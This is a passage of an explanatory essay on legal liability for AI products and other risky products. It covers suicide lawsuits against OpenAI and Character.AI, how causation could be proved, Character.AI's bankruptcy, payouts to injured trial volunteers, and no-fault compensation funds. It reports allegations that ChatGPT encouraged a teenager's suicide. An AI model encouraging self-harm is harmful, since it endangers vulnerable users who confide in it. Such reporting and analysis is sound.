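The conflict between recording risks and limiting liability is greater for detailed internal documents. A memo in which engineers identify a braking fault, estimate the repair cost and recommend waiting might prove that someone was careless in a particular crash, whereas a forecast of two serious injuries in ten million miles doesn't. But engineers need to write such memos so that the company can fix faults. In US federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, but no equivalent rule covers a frank risk assessment written beforehand.

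### Suing over a chatbot

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use. More families sued that November.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The attorney general blames ChatGPT for suicides and mass shootings and alleges that OpenAI released it "despite knowing the danger". The state is suing under a consumer protection law, so the families of those who died might not receive any money even if it wins.

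Families will probably find it harder to prove causation against a chatbot than against a car. Suppose a chatbot raises its users' risk of suicide by a fraction f. The chance that it caused any one user's death is then

f ÷ (1 + f).

Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so statistics alone would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk of suicide. If it raised the risk by 50%, it would be responsible for a third of the suicides among its users, but no family could win on that figure alone. Families therefore depend on what the chatbot said. Unlike most people trying to prove what influenced someone, they may have the complete conversation.

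### What a bankruptcy leaves for families

A plaintiff with a strong case still recovers little if the defendant can't pay. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, also faced suits over the deaths of young users, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities".

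A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims usually become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders and case costs are paid. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In early December, the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for its platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needs the court's approval.

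If injury claims added another $100 million and all creditors ranked equally, $32 million would pay about 21 cents on the dollar, before lawyers' fees. Claimants may recover more if the company had insurance. They can also usually keep suing other defendants, such as Google, which several families had named. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle some of the best-known cases, so people who sued later or haven't sued yet are probably most at risk of getting nothing.

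The buyer will probably get the platform free of most old claims, since bankruptcy courts often approve sales on those terms. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have reserved the right to object to a sale. But their demands on child safety and privacy would mainly protect future users.

A company with $30 million in assets that could cause $300 million of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Larger companies can have the same problem when the potential harm is larger. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite Anthropic's warning, in its share-offering documents, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

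### How injured trial volunteers get paid

TeGenero became insolvent within months of its 2006 London drug trial, which injured six men. Its insurance was reportedly limited to £2 million for all six. Many countries try to prevent this by requiring sponsors to arrange compensation before a trial starts.

| Country | Who pays an injured participant | Must the participant prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
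| Germany | Compulsory insurance, with at least €500,000 available for a death or permanent disability | No |
| France | The sponsor or its insurer, unless the sponsor proves it wasn't at fault; then a national fund can pay | No |
| United Kingdom | The sponsor, usually under a voluntary industry promise | Usually not, in company trials |
| India | The sponsor, by an official formula | No |
| United States | Nobody in particular | Usually yes, in court |

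India's formula multiplies a base amount by factors for the participant's age and prior risk of dying. The family of a healthy 30-year-old who died in a trial would get about 6.7 million rupees, well under $100,000. The family of a terminally ill patient of the same age would get an eighth as much, on the reasoning that the patient lost less time.

American researchers have no general duty to compensate injured participants, but in trials with more than minimal risk, they must tell participants whether any compensation is available. Their consent forms also cannot include a waiver of the right to sue for negligence. Software companies have no such restriction on their terms of service, and they often ask users to accept broad limits on liability.

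### Would a fund make the harm acceptable?

A company that expects its product to injure someone could set money aside before release. The United States has run a similar program for vaccines since 1988. It compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The family of someone killed by a covered vaccine gets $250,000, and people normally have to apply to the program before they can sue a manufacturer.

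The fund could be affordable. If a driverless fleet kills 0.15 people per 100 million miles and the fund pays $10 million per death, the company has to set aside 1.5 cents a mile. At the 2025 death rate for US traffic, it would have to set aside 11 cents a mile. If the company also had to cover any shortfall, it would have a reason to forecast honestly and make its fleet safer.

Defenders of such a fund can argue that it removes one of the worst features of early release, that one unlucky family bears the loss while society benefits. A bystander's family would get money within weeks, without having to prove how the software worked. The company could also speak more openly about danger, because admitting that harm was likely would no longer determine whether it had to pay.

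Critics can reply that the company has merely bought permission to injure people, and anyone who dies cannot be compensated at all. Some evidence suggests that payments can change how people think about an obligation. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centers in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents came late, apparently because they now thought of the extra time as something they could buy. Companies may react differently, since they already weigh costs, but a board that has already set aside compensation for two deaths might stop asking how to prevent the second.

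Critics of compensation funds are right to object when a company knows about a defect, because a fund could let it pay a fixed sum and leave a dangerous fault unrepaired. Their objection is much weaker for the risk that remains after a serious effort to remove it, because somebody will bear that loss with or without a fund. A fund could therefore pay every victim quickly, while leaving families free to sue for punitive damages when the company knew about the defect. It would also have to hold the money separately from the company's other assets, so that victims could still be paid if the company went bankrupt.
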